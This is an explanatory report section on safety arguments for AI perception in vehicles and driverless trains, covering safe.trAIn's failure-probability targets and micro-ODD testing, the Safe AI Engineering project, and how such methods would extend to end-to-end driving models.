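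As intermediate steps, Valeo planned to hand over the results for hardware to its advance development department in 2023 and test the software in 2024. These plans date from December 2022, so they show which results Valeo considered useful but not which ones reached customers. The weather monitor, for example, still needed ten seconds of images for a reliable result.

Valeo also planned to use its knowledge in the European project AIthena, and it continued to organise the SAIAD workshops on safe AI for automated driving. The fourth workshop took place in October 2022, after KI Absicherung had ended.

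### safe.trAIn and the driverless regional train

safe.trAIn, a German project that ended in March 2025, applied a similar kind of argument to railways. Its neural networks had to recognise people and objects on or near the track ahead of a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad describe five pillars of its safety argument:

- development processes adapted to perception;
- unconventional forms of redundancy;
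- an understanding of what causes the function's behaviour;
- tests with real and simulated data;
- monitoring in operation, including out-of-distribution detection.

The project's "landscape of AI concerns", published in 2024, guides this argument. Engineers start from a concern, such as unreliable confidence values, derive testable requirements, and choose performance measures to show that the solution is adequate. KI Absicherung had worked from concerns to measures and metrics in much the same way.

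In *safe.trAIn*, the final report of Hochschule Düsseldorf, Geerkens and Sieberichs name four typical AI safety concerns: shifts in the data, wrong labels, poor explainability and badly calibrated uncertainty. Each corresponds to an entry in KI Absicherung's list of twelve. One institute, Fraunhofer IKS, is documented as having worked on both projects. In safe.trAIn, it drew up argument trees with the Düsseldorf researchers for data quality, transparency, performance and robustness. Some of safe.trAIn's methods have a different origin, such as the Düsseldorf team's measures of data quality, which go back to a development method from the late 1990s.

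Reviewers from TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, assessed the methods for safeguarding data and networks. The Düsseldorf researchers had to defend their methods and metrics to these reviewers. This is a useful test because an outside reviewer has less reason than a developer to accept that a good score makes a train safer.

safe.trAIn also settled on a number. Thomas and Conrad report that the project considers a failure probability of 1 percent per demand appropriate, meaning that the system may fail in one of 100 situations in which it has to act. About 300 independent encounters without a failure would support this limit at 95 percent confidence.

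The figure does not apply to pedestrian detection in cars, because a car that met 50 relevant pedestrians a day would miss one every two days. Such encounters are much rarer on railways. According to a study that Thomas and Conrad cite, train drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to notice and react in time. An automatic system that failed in 1 percent of cases might therefore compare well with a driver. Assuming instead that drivers make one error in 1,000 hours would lead to a much stricter target. Thomas and Conrad want the human comparison re-examined before anyone relies on it.

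Conventional standards require testers to measure how much of the program code their tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network, since processing one randomly chosen image can run most of the code. To connect requirements with a trained network, Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs", such as rain at dusk with a partly hidden person. For each one, engineers check that the training data contain enough examples and that the network performs well.

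This gives the tester more specific requirements but also requires more tests. If the 1 percent limit had to hold separately in 50 micro-ODDs, the 300 encounters would become 15,000. Even with such measures, Thomas and Conrad expect a single network to reach only a low level of safety integrity. They therefore recommend adding a second, different component to check it, which matches KI Absicherung's premise that a DNN needs additional measures around it.

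### Safe AI Engineering

The clearest case of stated adoption is a new project in the KI Familie, which Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes as building on the results of KI Absicherung. The project runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million, compared with €41 million for KI Absicherung.

Many of the same organisations are taking part, including Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Opel, Intel, DLR, the FZI research centre, Fraunhofer and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD. Fraunhofer IKS does not name BMW or Audi among the partners. The new partners include TÜV AI.Lab and Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. The project aims to produce a safety argument that can support official approval, and these two should help because people who know how approval works can object to a weak argument early.

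The partners again use pedestrian detection as their example. They plan to develop their method in three use cases of increasing complexity, with real and synthetic data, and to cover the whole life of the function, from planning to monitoring on the road. They now work with ISO/PAS 8800, which did not exist when KI Absicherung ended, as well as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Fraunhofer IKS is co-leading the work on formal foundations for the safety argument. It aims to derive safety requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards and write the requirements as contracts for individual components and for the complete function. It would then calculate how far the system fulfils each contract and how much confidence to place in the argument.

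This addresses a gap in KI Absicherung's example contract, which set no limit on how often the detector could violate the guarantee. "Degree of fulfilment" will need a careful definition, though, because an average over all encounters can hide a group of pedestrians whom the detector always misses.

The institute also contributes APIKS, a software platform that connects the perception function to a driving simulator such as CARLA. Engineers can use it to see what the whole car does after a missed detection, which tests on single images don't show. Fraunhofer IKS describes the project's planned methods and demonstrators but gives no miss rates or completed safety argument. The project passed its halfway point at the end of August 2026.

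### Pedestrian detectors and end-to-end driving

Safe AI Engineering, safe.trAIn and the revised safety concerns all treat perception as a separate function. A network detects what is around the vehicle, and other components determine the vehicle's response. An end-to-end driving model can combine these tasks, turning camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking.

ISO/PAS 8800 is broader, since ISO does not restrict it to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. It applies to any AI that has to meet safety requirements, and an end-to-end model clearly does. But a manufacturer would get only general principles from it and would have to work out the details.

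Parts of KI Absicherung's argument would still be useful for such a model. Engineers would still need to describe the ODD, check the training data and look for unfamiliar images. The unsafe control action that Valeo analysed, failing to brake for a pedestrian in the critical zone, would be the same. But the example safety contract would not work, because the model may never output a box whose position and confidence a tester could check.

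Testers would have to judge the car's behaviour instead, and recorded images are of limited use for this. If the model brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the camera images should change from that point, but the recording stays the same. Each test therefore needs a real drive or a simulator that responds to the car's actions. Supporting a given limit would take as many independent encounters as before, each a complete approach to a pedestrian.

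Researchers have begun to develop safety arguments for vision-language-action models, which use camera images and language to choose driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) is one example.
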